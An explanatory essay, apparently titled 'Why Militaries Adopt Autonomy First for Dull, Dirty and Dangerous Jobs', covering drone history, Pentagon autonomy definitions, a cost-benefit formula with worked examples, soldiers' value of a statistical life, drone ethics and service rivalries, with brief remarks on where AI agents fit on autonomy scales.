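# Why Militaries Adopt Autonomy First for Dull, Dirty and Dangerous Jobs, and Whether AI Agents Will Follow the Same Path

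## What do "dull, dirty and dangerous" and "autonomy" mean?

Military planners and robot builders use the stock phrase "dull, dirty and dangerous" for jobs they would rather give to a machine than a person. A dull job is tedious or very long, a dirty one involves contamination, and a dangerous one is likely to kill or injure the person doing it. Planners in the US defence department (the Pentagon) have used the phrase since at least 2001 to explain what uncrewed aircraft are for.

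The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005) gives real examples of dull, dirty and dangerous missions. The dull example is the 30-hour round trip that B-2 bomber crews flew from Missouri to Serbia during the Kosovo war of 1999. Each plane carried three pilots instead of the usual two, but fatigue was still unit commanders' main worry, and they thought crews could fly for about 40 hours at most. The dirty example dates from 1946 to 1948, when the US Air Force and Navy flew unmanned B-17 bombers and F6F fighters into the clouds of nuclear explosions to collect radioactive samples. The dangerous example is reconnaissance. In North Africa in the Second World War, one American reconnaissance group lost 25% of its pilots, while the loss rate for bomber crews over Germany was 5%. The Roadmap's case for machines is that they stay alert longer than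 people, and that losing one means fewer deaths and less political damage.

### What the Pentagon's planners meant

The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Roadmap 2000-2025* (April 2001) briefly defines "dull", "dirty" and "dangerous" by example in its executive summary. For "the dull", one hovering aircraft with several sensors could cover the same area as ten or more human sentries. For "the dirty", aircraft could survey ground after a nuclear, biological or chemical attack without risk to human life. For "the dangerous", armed uncrewed aircraft could take over the suppression of enemy air defences (attacking the radars and missiles that shoot planes down), which crews in EA-6s and F-16s were doing at the time.

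The examples don't fit the three categories neatly. The sentry case has little to do with boredom, as the planners argued that a shrinking force needed machines to stretch the people it had. The dirty case is another kind of danger, because radiation and nerve agents kill, and the planners noted that American pilots in the late 1940s had exposed themselves to life-threatening radiation on similar flights. The dangerous case was a forecast, made when the Pentagon had 90 uncrewed aircraft in the field and used them for reconnaissance in 2001.

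The next edition, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *UAV Roadmap 2002* (2002), kept all three definitions almost unchanged. It added "automated cuing algorithms", software that points an operator to things worth a look, to the description of the sentry aircraft, so the planners now pictured the machine doing some of the watching as well as the flying.

### What researchers mean, when they define the words at all

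Academic roboticists use the phrase even more loosely. In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous*, Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 919 peer-reviewed robotics papers from 1980 to 2024 that used the phrase. Only 25 (2.7%) defined any of the three words. Only 80 (8.7%) named a specific job, and those papers named 96 different jobs in total, most often pilot, soldier and farmer. About a fifth of the 919 papers cited a source for the phrase, but only 15 of those citations led to a definition. The review excluded books and government reports, so its figures describe academic writing and can't show how carefully military planners think.

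The definitions that do exist differ. Clark (2000) took "dull" to mean flights too long for a pilot to endure physically, while Deputy (2009) took it to mean lapses in human attention. Hayashi and colleagues (2011) gave the example of directing visitors in a shopping mall for hours. For "dangerous", Carafano and colleagues (2008) gave the example of disarming a homemade bomb. De Boisboissel (2015) meant threats too fast for people to react to in time, which is a different idea because the problem is human speed.

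Nakajima and colleagues drew on social scientists' more careful definitions. Dangerous work is work that injures people or risks harming them. This is hard to measure by counting injuries per 10,000 workers, because some estimates suggest that official records miss up to 70% of injuries at work. Rates for small occupations also vary widely from year to year. A few deaths can make elephant training look like one of the deadliest jobs in the country, although in most years no elephant trainer dies at work.

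Dirty work, in a tradition that goes back to the sociologist Everett Hughes in 1962, is work that carries a stigma. The stigma can come from garbage or corpses, but it can also come from serving people whom others look down on, or from doing something that seems immoral. A debt collector does dirty work at a clean desk. Dull work, finally, is repetitive work in which the worker has little say. (Confusingly, the social scientists' word for that say is also "autonomy".)

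Outsiders and workers often disagree about which jobs are dull or dirty. Refuse collectors in the United States get hurt or ill through work at 3.6 times the national average rate, and 57% of them report making repetitive motions continually. Yet in field studies they also talk about comradeship, the variety of the tasks and the people they meet on their routes. A US government safety institute recommends trucks with a mechanical arm, which need one driver with a joystick instead of a crew. Those trucks would prevent many back injuries but take away much of what the collectors like about the job. Nakajima and colleagues cite a similar case from India, where walking miles for firewood looks like drudgery to a visitor, but some of the women who do it value the time together.

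The military examples still hold. A 30-hour bombing flight is exhausting and a 25% loss rate is dangerous, no matter who describes them. The problem is mostly with "dull", which is often the judgement of someone who doesn't do the job and may want to buy a machine to do it.

### Is anyone on board, and who decides?

The phrase also blurs the difference between having no person aboard a machine and having no person make its decisions. "Uncrewed" ("unmanned" in older documents) means only that no one is aboard. Under the Pentagon dictionary definition that the planners quoted in 2002, an uncrewed aircraft "can fly autonomously or be piloted remotely".

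The Predator, an American reconnaissance aircraft that the Air Force later armed, shows the difference. Nobody was on board, but a pilot flew it from a ground station with a stick and rudder pedals. By 2005, crews in the United States had kept Predators over Afghanistan and Iraq for nearly two years, on an almost unbroken string of day-long flights, by working four-hour shifts. People still had to fly these long missions, but a tired pilot could now hand over and go home. Operators of the other American models in service in 2001 mostly entered changes of route and altitude with a mouse and keyboard, which takes less skill but still requires a person to choose the route.

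The Air Force Research Laboratory devised a ten-level scale for how much an aircraft does by itself, from "remotely guided" at level 1, through replanning a route on board at level 4, to "fully autonomous swarms" at level 10. In 2001 the planners put Global Hawk, a large, uncrewed high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, between levels 2 and 3. A Global Hawk had flown from Florida to Portugal and back the year before, but the aircraft rated low because it made few decisions itself along the way.

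Those levels concern flying and teamwork. The Pentagon classifies weapons separately, by who picks the target, under Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets by itself (definition reproduced in DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). This includes weapons with a supervisor who can override them but need not approve each shot. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. As Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, US policy does not require a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack, though officials and commentators often say it does.

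Four machines cover most of the range from remote control to autonomy:

| Machine | Is anyone on board? | Who decides what it does? | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb disposal robot | No | An operator, movement by movement | Remotely controlled |
| Pre-programmed drone | No | People, before launch; the drone follows their route | Low: nobody steers, but the drone chooses nothing |
| Missile defence gun on a warship | Yes, the ship's crew | The gun's computer picks incoming missiles and fires; the crew can stop it | Supervised autonomy |
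| AI agent | The question doesn't apply | The software chooses the steps; a person sets the goal and may approve some actions | Anywhere from supervised autonomy upwards, depending on its permissions |

People most often misclassify the second row. Many American reconnaissance drones in the Vietnam War flew stored routes, and a drone doing this can look very independent from the ground. The third row is the reverse of the first, with a full crew aboard and a machine that chooses its own targets. The US Department of Defense's 2012 policy let forces use supervised autonomous weapons in this way to defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the weapons did not select people as targets.

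A machine's place on the scale also depends on what its owners allow. The clearest example in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) is the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can recognise and track targets and could, by some measures, carry out a whole attack by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decided whether to attack or abort. That rule made the drone semi-autonomous, so changing the rule could move it up the scale without any change to the drone itself.

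AI agents are an extreme version of this. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, with little direction at each step. Its owner can make it ask permission before every action, or let it work overnight and report in the morning. If it only ranks options and a person formally chooses, it is decision support, and arguably not on the scale. The Pentagon's categories don't help much, because the directive behind them covers weapon systems. The company Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI systems would plan, test and carry out multi-step actions, and Just Security's analyst finds it unclear where such systems would fall. A White House memorandum in 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. The Pentagon is now setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term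 deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, but you can't tell from the name who will make which decisions.

### The niche-first pattern as a claim that could be false

The phrase implies a prediction, the niche-first pattern, that machines enter an organisation through a few narrow, unattractive jobs and spread from there. One way to test it is to rank a force's jobs by length, by contamination and by exposure, using records from before the machines arrived. Exposure means the time people spend where they can be killed or injured, or their chance of being killed or injured per mission. If the pattern holds, machines enter regular service earlier in the high-ranking jobs than in the low-ranking ones, and later uses grow out of those first jobs, with the same machines or in the same units.

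Jobs have to be ranked by how dull, dirty or dangerous they are before checking which were automated first, because the terms can describe almost any job. Soldier and pilot are among the most common examples in the robotics papers, and the planners conceded in 2005 that "any flight can be dull or dangerous at times". If most of what an army does qualifies, then nearly any first use of a robot will seem to confirm the pattern. Under de Boisboissel's definition of danger, even automatic missile defence would count as support, although forces adopted it for its speed. A rival explanation, which also has to be ruled out, is that machines may simply go first wherever the task is easy. Flying in circles for a day is dull, but it is also much easier to automate than a dogfight.

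Evidence against the pattern would include a machine that entered service early in a job that was not long, contaminated or especially deadly. It would also include a job that people kept doing for decades although it ranked high on these traits and a workable machine existed. If machines never left their first jobs, the claim that they spread to other jobs would fail.

Cases of people taking such a job back from machines would also weaken the claim, and there has been at least one. In 1948 the US Air Force decided that the risk of sampling nuclear clouds was "manageable" and replaced its uncrewed planes with crewed F-84 jets, whose pilots wore 60-pound lead suits. Some of those pilots later died, either because the suits trapped them after a crash or from the long-term effects of radiation. Crewed sampling flights continued into the 1990s. One reversal doesn't disprove a general tendency,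 but it shows that even one of the dirtiest jobs can go back to people when a machine is already doing it successfully.

We also need to apply the test separately to taking people out of the vehicle and to handing decisions to the machine. A remote-controlled bomb disposal robot is evidence about removing people, but almost none about handing over decisions. Handing over decisions matters more for AI agents, since most of them do desk work, where nobody was in danger to begin with.

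## Why would it pay to give these jobs to machines first?

Suppose a commander can send either a person or a machine on the same mission. The machine spares the person some risk and may save working hours. In return, the unit has to buy the machine, learn to use it and pay for each outing, and the machine will sometimes fail where a person would have succeeded. All of this fits into one line:

**Net gain per mission = pV + w − c − qL − K/N**

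- *p* is the chance of losing the person on the mission, and *V* is the value the force places on avoiding that loss. Multiplied together, they give the worth of the risk avoided.
- *w* is the value of the labour saved.
- *c* is the machine's cost per mission, including replacements for machines that enemies or accidents destroy.
- *q* is the added chance of failure compared with sending a person, and *L* is the cost of one failure.
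- *K* is the fixed cost of integration (training, radios, spare parts, new procedures), and *N* is the number of missions that share it.

If the result is above zero, the machine is worth using. Armed forces rarely calculate this for each mission, but it predicts which jobs will go to machines first if cost drives the choice.

### Two worked examples

The numbers here are illustrative. They are round figures, not measurements, and V is $10 million throughout.

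A bomb disposal robot spares a technician the walk up to the bomb. If that walk carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of death and a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding it is worth $10,000. The robot saves no labour, because the technician still has to steer it. A stuck robot mostly means lost time and repairs. If the robot fails on 2 more missions per 100 than a person would, and each failure costs $10,000, the extra failures cost $200 per mission, far less than the $10,000 benefit.

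The driver of a supply truck in a quiet area is in little danger, so making the truck driverless is worth only $500 in reduced risk, plus $300 in saved labour. A failure costs more than it does for the robot, because the truck may crash or block the road for everyone behind it. The last column shows the same truck on a route 40 times as deadly.

| | Bomb disposal robot | Truck, quiet area | Truck, deadly route |
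|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a person (p) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Risk avoided (pV) | +$10,000 | +$500 | +$20,000 |
| Labour saved (w) | $0 | +$300 | +$300 |
| Machine's cost (c) | −$3,000 | −$400 | −$400 |
| Added failures (qL) | −$200 | −$500 | −$500 |
| Share of integration (K/N) | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| **Net gain per mission** | **+$5,800** | **−$1,100** | **+$18,400** |

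The truck breaks even when the risk avoided is worth $1,600, which happens at a p of about 1 in 6,250.

But danger is only one term, and the others can outweigh it. If the quiet road stays as safe as it was but failures and integration cost only $50 each, the truck gains $300 per trip. If the bomb stays as deadly but only a tenth as many missions share the fixed cost, integration costs $10,000 per mission and the robot loses $3,200. So a job where mistakes cost little and the machine fits in easily can go to a machine before a much more dangerous job.

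The deadly route is probably less attractive than it looks in the table, because the cost of a failure would rise with the danger. A truck that stalls under fire exposes the people behind it. If the truck fails 1% more often than a human driver, and one in five of those failures leads to a death, the added failures cost $20,000 per trip. The gain of $18,400 then becomes a loss of $1,100, the same loss as in the quiet area.

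On a dull job, p may be close to zero, and the gain comes from w, or from a negative q if the machine stays alert when a tired crew would not. On a dirty job, p is easy to underestimate because radiation can kill years later. The US Air Force in effect assumed a low p when it returned to crewed sampling flights in 1948.

The benefits of remote control and autonomy also come from different terms. Taking the person out of the vehicle gains pV, while letting the machine make the decisions mostly gains w, because the operator was already safe. *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2015) argues that more autonomous drones can't offer American crews extra protection, since the crews already sit far from the battlefield. The danger that justified the first machines therefore does little to justify giving them more independence later. The case for an AI agent that does office work has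 to rest on saved labour, failures with minor consequences, and easy integration.

### Where does V come from?

V is what economists call the value of a statistical life. They work it out from the extra pay people accept for small risks, so it isn't the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 workers each accept an extra $100 a year for a job that carries an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of death that year, one of them will die on average, and the group will have received $10 million. The $10 million in the examples is close to the median estimate from American labour market studies.

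US soldiers seem to accept risk for far less. Greenberg, Greenstone and colleagues (2021), in *The Heterogeneous Value of a Statistical Life*, studied 430,000 Army soldiers who finished their first term between 2002 and 2010 and were deciding whether to reenlist. The Army's reenlistment bonuses varied by occupation and changed at irregular times, and the risk of death varied too. The four-year death rate for infantrymen rose from 3.5 per 1,000 in 2002 to 24.6 in 2007. This variation let the researchers compare how soldiers responded to money and to danger.

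An extra $1,000 in bonus raised the reenlistment rate by 0.46 percentage points, and one more expected death per 1,000 soldiers lowered it by about 0.26 points. So a bonus of roughly $565 made up for an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, which puts the value of a statistical life at around $565,000. Across the different models, the average estimate was generally between $500,000 and $900,000.

With those values, avoiding a 1 in 1,000 risk of death is worth only $500 to $900, so the robot in the bomb disposal example loses $3,300 to $3,700 per mission. It breaks even when V reaches $4.2 million. If the Army valued soldiers' lives only as much as soldiers' own choices imply, it would have left the job to the technician.

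There are good reasons to doubt that V should be so low, including the method used to estimate it. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, disputes the idea that dangerous jobs pay extra. The Army study avoids some of the usual problems, because a single employer sets the bonuses and soldiers know a lot about the risks. But in the researchers' most flexible model, higher risk made about a tenth of the soldiers more likely to stay. Money and fear don't explain the whole decision, and some soldiers probably stay out of loyalty to their unit or belief in the war.

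Another reason is that the people who accept risk for the least money end up in the riskiest jobs. At the same risk of 8 deaths per 1,000 over four years, Greenberg and colleagues put the value of a statistical life at $370,000 for men in combat occupations and $2.8 million for men in other occupations. Taken literally, those figures would justify spending the least on protecting the infantry, a policy few people would accept.

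One of the team's findings does support starting with the deadliest jobs. For men in combat occupations, V rose from $180,000 at a risk of 1 per 1,000 to $2.02 million at 24 per 1,000, so each added unit of risk costs more to compensate than the last. Because V rises with p, the value of avoiding a risk grows faster than the risk itself.

### Why an army may pay more than soldiers ask

A soldier's choice about a bonus also leaves out what other people lose if the soldier dies. The Army has to recruit and train a replacement, the family loses a son or daughter, and the government may lose support for the war.

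Spending on armour gives a rough idea of what the Army will pay to save a soldier's life. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas US Army Operations* (Rohlfs and Sullivan, 2013) estimates that replacing light vehicles with better-protected ones cost between $1.1 million and $24.6 million for each infantry life saved. Its preferred estimates were below $7.5 million, the threshold it used for good value. The Army then bought even heavier vehicles. According to Inside Defense's *MRAP Money*, these cost $600,000 each, about three times as much as the medium ones, and Rohlfs and Sullivan found that they saved no more lives. The office that ran the heavy vehicle programme disputed this. The buyers couldn't have known the cost per life in advance, so these estimates don't give an exact V, but even the lowest is higher than the average value from the reenlistment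 study.

Politics raises V further. Political scientists use "casualty aversion" for the public's discomfort with military deaths and its resistance to operations with heavy casualties, and Walsh and Schulzke call it a powerful constraint on how democracies fight. In their later book, *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), they note that American support for the wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan fell as casualties rose. They also discuss research by Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler, who found that Americans tolerate quite heavy losses when they expect to win. The political part of V is therefore probably largest in wars that are going badly or that seem optional.

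Pilots also risk capture. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down and captured the American pilot Gary Powers, which led to a diplomatic standoff, and a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev collapsed. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg argues in MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* that the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone, because nobody would have been in a Soviet prison. You can't test that claim, but it explains why a government might value removing the pilot at far more than $10 million times the chance of a crash.

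### A weak rival, and a loss you can replace

The formula compares a machine with the person who would otherwise do the job. Sometimes that person would do it badly, as on very long flights that exhaust a crew. Sometimes nobody would do it at all. The machine then saves no labour and spares nobody any risk, so its benefit is that the mission gets done.

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a mission is worth $20,000 when it succeeds, and a machine succeeds only half the time. Each mission costs $3,000 for the machine and $1,000 for its share of integration. If a person could do the job safely and reliably, sending the machine would waste $14,000 on average, with $10,000 lost to failed missions and $4,000 spent on costs. If nobody would go, sending the same machine would gain $6,000 on average. This is a strong reason for unreliable early machines to appear first where people can't or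 won't go, since there is no better option there.

The same logic can hide harm. In *Putting Lethal Force on the Table*, Andresen objects to the common argument that drones spare civilians because they are more precise than cruise missiles. He notes that the United States has used drones in populated areas outside active war zones, where it could have used no other weapon, so the alternative was often no strike. He concludes that drones put more civilians at risk.

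The other advantage is that a force can replace a lost machine. In *Military Expanding Role of Robots on the Battlefield*, Bearden interviewed a former Marine who had lost five bomb disposal robots in seven months in western Iraq. Asked whether he would otherwise have lost five soldiers, the former Marine, who by then worked for the robots' manufacturer, said it was possible. Another company's robot did 17 missions before a bomb destroyed it.

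The second robot is a useful check on the $3,000 in the first example. At $100,000, the low end of the prices Bearden gives, a robot that lasts 17 missions costs about $5,900 per mission, and the gain in the example shrinks from $5,800 to $2,900. At the high end, $200,000, the robot would lose money. But a job that destroys a robot every 17 missions is probably also much deadlier for people than 1 in 1,000. If a technician would have died in only a tenth of the cases where the robot was destroyed, p would be 1 in 170, and the gain even with the expensive robot would be over $45,000 per mission. Operators take more chances with a robot than with a colleague, so robot losses aren't a direct measure of the risk to people, but heavy losses can be a sign that the job is a good one to give to machines.

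### Is it wrong to send a person?

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that using uncrewed aircraft is a moral duty. Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, quotes his central idea, the "principle of unnecessary risk". The argument runs roughly like this:

1. If someone orders another person to achieve a good goal, they should not expose that person to lethal risk unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means can't.
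2. This holds when other things are equal, and only if the safer means don't violate justice or make the world worse.
3. Uncrewed aircraft protect their pilots without getting in the way of their acting justly.
4. So commanders who have a justified mission are obliged to use them.

Strawser doesn't put a price on the soldier's life, so the duty he proposes can hold even where the net gain is negative. Failure still matters, because if a pilot on board would do the job better, the risk is no longer unnecessary. The argument covers only justified missions. Within those limits, Jenkins (2014) explains in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, Strawser sees drones as essentially no different from other accepted weapons that let soldiers fight from a safer distance.

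Some critics reply that accepting risk is part of being a soldier. The philosopher Michael Walzer makes the best version of this argument, holding that soldiers must try to spare civilians even at some risk to themselves. In the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO lost nobody in a campaign that killed about 500 civilians, and the military ethicist Martin Cook noted that its bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower. Olsthoorn answers that drones can remove this trade-off between the safety of pilots and civilians, because with nobody on board they can fly lower and slower than crewed aircraft and send back detailed pictures. If a crewed flight would put both the pilot and civilians in more danger, Walzer's principle gives no reason to insist on it.

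A more serious objection is that a government that risks no soldiers may use force more often. Economists call this moral hazard, where people take more risks because someone else bears the losses, as a driver with good insurance might. If drones lead to wars or strikes that should never have happened, they make the world worse, and Strawser's second condition fails. Strawser accepts part of this objection. In a passage quoted in *The Morality of Killing* (2012), a blog post that rejects his view, he writes that it is "certainly possible" that drones could lower the costs of going to war.

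The objection is somewhat ugly because it relies on soldiers' deaths to keep politicians careful. A technician's death next to a bomb does nothing to prevent an unjust war. The objection is also much weaker against bomb disposal robots and supply trucks than against armed drones, since having a good bomb disposal robot is less likely to lead a government to start a war.

### Do people support force more when it is safer?

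Researchers have tested the objection mostly on the public. Early in 2015, Walsh and Schulzke gave over 3,000 Americans made-up news stories about a planned US attack, varying the method (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) and the goal, such as fighting terrorists or stopping mass killings. Readers supported drone attacks more than ground attacks whatever the goal. But the effect was small, about the same size as the difference in support between men and women, and they doubt that it would change many decisions about war unless the public was almost evenly split.

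The effect also seems modest in Europe. Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (*Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, 2025) surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany about a fictional attack on al-Qaeda bases in Yemen. On a scale from 1 to 7, average support was 4.00 for drones and 3.77 for paratroopers. Most of that difference came from Poland and one of two Italian samples, and there was no clear difference in Germany. Telling people that no soldiers would be at risk only raised the average to 4.06. Telling them that drone strikes have often killed civilians lowered support by more than a point.

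Even the small effect may not come from safety. People told that the government has chosen drones may picture a different kind of war from people told that it has chosen ground troops. To rule this out, *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020) reports three new experiments in which readers learned that the weather had decided the method. Support was then the same for drones and ground troops. CNAS (2016), an American think tank, also warns against explaining public support by the risk to pilots alone, because people may care about escalation, civilians and friendly troops on the ground.

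Walsh and Schulzke's 2018 book directly tests for moral hazard. People who read about a risky military operation consistently wanted to try the available peaceful options first, whether or not the operation used drones. They also cared more about civilian deaths when no American soldiers were at risk. Walsh and Schulzke add that if safer weapons do make force easier to use, they may also make it easier to stop a massacre that nobody would otherwise risk soldiers to stop.

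The evidence on voters mostly goes against the strong form of the objection, but the evidence on the people who order strikes is more worrying. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2018) used wargames with national security professionals to compare crises with and without drones. He argues drones make leaders use force more often but also help keep crises from escalating. In 2025, NATO countries typically tried to shoot down Russian drones that entered NATO airspace, but they intercepted three Russian fighter jets over Estonia without trying to shoot them down. According to MIT News, Lin-Greenberg thinks governments retaliate less over a lost drone, and he warns of the moral hazard for leaders who see drones as cheap.

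This changes the formula because N is no longer fixed. If cheap missions lead to more missions, the integration cost is spread over more of them, which makes the next one more attractive. A unit that has paid for the radios, training and spare parts can also try the machine on a second job for much less than it spent to start the first. The formula leaves out civilians killed by strikes that hit their intended targets, and their number can grow with N.

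## Do beliefs and service rivalries explain the choice better than costs?

The net-gain formula assumes everyone agrees on the value of avoiding a death and the cost of fitting in a machine. In practice officials decide both, and their careers, loyalties and memories of earlier wars can affect their judgment. The political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald argue in *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025) that these factors largely determined which uncrewed systems the United States bought. They count missiles, mines and satellites as uncrewed systems too, and ask why the Pentagon spent so much on large remotely controlled aircraft such as the Predator and its successor, the Reaper.

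They rank service identity as the most important factor, meaning what each armed service thinks it is for and which machines it prizes. At the book's launch at the Hoover Institution, a think tank, Schneider added two beliefs that had spread through the Pentagon: that Americans will support a war only if few Americans die in it, and that a new technology sometimes transforms warfare, giving whoever adopts it first a large advantage.

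### From Vietnam to the Predator

The generals who ran the Vietnam War thought America won wars by killing the enemy faster than it lost its own people. Many younger officers came home believing that television pictures of dead Americans had turned the public against the war, and that the next one had to be short, with few American deaths. Schneider and Macdonald retell this story in a podcast, and the Hoover Institution's *Airland Unmanned Battle* covers its beginning.

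These officers then rose to positions where they could act on the belief. In the 1980s the Army's new doctrine, AirLand Battle, called for remotely piloted vehicles. In 1984 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger made reasonable assurance of public support a condition for sending troops to fight.

Losses in Lebanon led the United States to act on the belief by buying the Pioneer, an Israeli-designed drone. In October 1983 suicide bombers killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut, and soon afterwards Syrian forces shot down Navy aircraft and captured an airman. Israel had used its drones alongside crewed aircraft to find and attack air defences, but Weinberger and the Navy mainly wanted a replacement for risky crewed reconnaissance flights.

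In the 1990s, American deaths in Somalia and the search for a pilot shot down over Bosnia strengthened the belief. After the September 2001 attacks, the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq brought huge budgets and a need to watch people for days at a time. Robert Gates, who became defence secretary in 2006, wanted far more drones overhead than the Air Force was offering. In 2008 he dismissed its chief of staff, Michael Moseley, after failures in handling nuclear weapons and long arguments over priorities, and chose a successor who favoured drones. According to a retired general in the Hoover Institution's *War Against Terror*, the Air Force eventually had about 65 drone patrols in the air at once.

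This history also explains why the aircraft were remotely controlled. Their buyers accepted high costs and little automation so that they could keep Americans far from danger and still control who was killed. Believers in a technological revolution instead wanted fast networks of sensors and long-range weapons that needed less human direction. Their leading thinker, Andrew Marshall, ran a small Pentagon office with no budget for buying weapons. He spread his ideas through war games, research grants and protégés, but Macdonald thinks beliefs stick better when people learn them in a war than in a seminar.

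The belief that Americans have little tolerance for military casualties was partly wrong. Schneider learned it as a new Air Force officer in 2005, then found out in graduate school that later research had shown Americans accept losses more readily when they expect to win. The best reason to treat beliefs as a separate cause is that even mistaken ones can drive purchases.

### Why that arsenal suits Ukraine badly

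The Predator and Reaper are expensive, easy to shoot down and few in number. The war in Ukraine has favored cheap, expendable machines. In the Hoover Institution's *Autonomy Now* (2025), the military analyst Michael Kofman estimated that the two sides were producing around 1.5 million drones a year. He also said that the other side starts to catch up with a new tactic or technology after three or four months.

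American buyers struggled to work this way even when they tried. The Army wanted a small drone that one soldier could launch, at a target price of $1,000. According to Michael Brown, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, the Army added so many special features that development took several years and the price reached $17,000. The idea was to send three drones and accept losing two, but at that price a soldier has to look after each one.

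The mismatch is more about price and numbers than autonomy. Kofman said in 2025 that people were piloting nearly everything in the war. A team flying small attack drones might need three people and a driver, plus a second team for the night, and many of them worked within reach of enemy fire. Cheap drones gave both armies more firepower but did little to take people out of danger, which was what American buyers had wanted.

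But the arsenal's poor fit with the war in Ukraine doesn't show that the original choice was irrational. The Taliban had almost nothing that could shoot down a Predator, so it made sense to pay for endurance and control. In a review of *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, Hutto asks whether to blame the arsenal's weaknesses on the people who shaped it or on the wars they happened to face, and notes that Schneider and Macdonald don't say.

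### Money, and how much an organisation must change

Michael Horowitz offers an explanation closer to the formula. In his adoption-capacity theory, from *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), two things determine whether a military takes up an innovation. The first is money, including the cost of each unit and whether civilian industry already makes something similar. The second is how much the organisation must change. Horowitz expects change to be harder for organisations that are old, define their main task narrowly and spend little on experiments.

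Suicide bombing shows why financial cost and organizational change should be considered separately. It costs little, but it requires a militant group to recruit and operate differently, and older groups with settled methods were less likely to adopt it than young ones. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both money and organizational change, which is why few navies have mastered them.

In the formula, money is mostly *c*, the machine's cost per mission, and organisational change is mostly *K*, the fixed cost of integration. Horowitz developed the theory mainly to compare countries and armed groups, but it can also apply to the branches of one military. The Air Force already had runways, mechanics and pilots when the Predator arrived, so it had less to change than the Army.

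The two explanations overlap. A general who believes that casualties lose wars puts a higher value on avoiding a death, *V*, and a service's dislike of a machine raises *K*. Schneider and Macdonald's earlier paper, *Looking back to look forward*, even suggests that autonomous systems may be most revolutionary in reducing political and economic costs. Schneider and Macdonald disagree with a cost explanation over whether officials revise these values when the evidence changes, and whether they apply them equally to every machine.

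### Why unglamorous jobs meet less resistance

Ehrhard (2010), in *Air Force UAVs*, looked for cases of pilots obstructing drones between about 1960 and 2000 and found none of any consequence, which is evidence against the idea that pilots fought drones to protect their jobs. He was a retired Air Force colonel advising the service's chief of staff when the study came out, so he had some reason to judge the service kindly. But he also criticises it for pursuing drones in the early 1970s before the technology was ready.

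The study comes from a larger comparison of the US services. The Air Force got only one drone system into operational use in its first three decades of trying. The other services had similar records, but for different reasons. The Air Force's fast, long-range drones had to compete with satellites, cruise missiles and crewed spy planes, which usually did the job better. The Army had been trying since 1955 to get a drone that could see over the next hill. When the Pentagon made the services develop drones together, the Army's designs also had to meet the demands of the Navy and Marines, who wanted aircraft that could take off vertically. Ehrhard found aviators in the other services less welcoming to drones than those in the Air Force, where rivalry between the bomber and fighter commands encouraged new designs.

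Resistance appeared when drones came close to the work pilots valued most. James Roche, Air Force secretary from 2001, recalls in the Hoover Institution's *American Primacy and the Information Revolution* that Air Force and Navy pilots would not accept attack drones, because they thought crewed planes could do the job better. In *War Against Terror*, retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan describes a kind of bargain in which the service would take on drone surveillance as long as it didn't come at the expense of fighter pilots. The Navy planned an attack drone for its aircraft carriers but ended up with one that refuels other planes.

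So pilots did not object to the machine itself. A pilot earns status and promotion by flying and fighting, and circling over a road for 20 hours brings little of either, so pilots lose little when a drone does that job. Even the people who flew the drones felt the difference in status, and Leon Panetta, a later defence secretary, thought they needed a special award because their work lacked a fighter pilot's glory.

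Ground robots seem to follow the same rule, though the evidence is thinner. A bomb disposal robot makes the walk to the bomb but leaves the technician in charge, which may be why the former Marine in Bearden's article could lose five robots and keep using them. The Army's Future Combat Systems programme put robots beside new armoured vehicles, which are central to how the Army sees itself. Schneider and Macdonald say that the Army concentrated on the crewed vehicles and neglected the networks the robots needed. Besides these cultural problems, the Army couldn't get enough secure bandwidth, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan drained its modernisation money.

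But the services are also reluctant to pay for jobs that nobody wants to defend. Ehrhard thinks the biggest obstacle across all the services was fighters' reluctance to spend money on support. During the cuts after the Cold War, one senior fighter pilot told him that "we can't afford to have anything but shooters". This helps explain why money for drones so often came from outside the services. The intelligence budget paid for more than 40% of American investment in drones between 1960 and 2000, twice as much as the next largest source. When the Air Force took over spy flights from the secret National Reconnaissance Office in the 1970s, it kept the crewed U-2 and dropped the drones.

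### What each explanation predicts

| | Net gain | Adoption capacity | Beliefs and service identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which machines? | Those that save the most lives or labour for their cost | Those the force can afford and fit into existing units | Those that keep Americans out of danger and resemble what the service already prizes |
| Who buys them? | Whoever has the deadliest or longest job, or one that people can't do | Organisations with money and a habit of experimenting | The service whose identity they suit, or one that fears a rival will get them |
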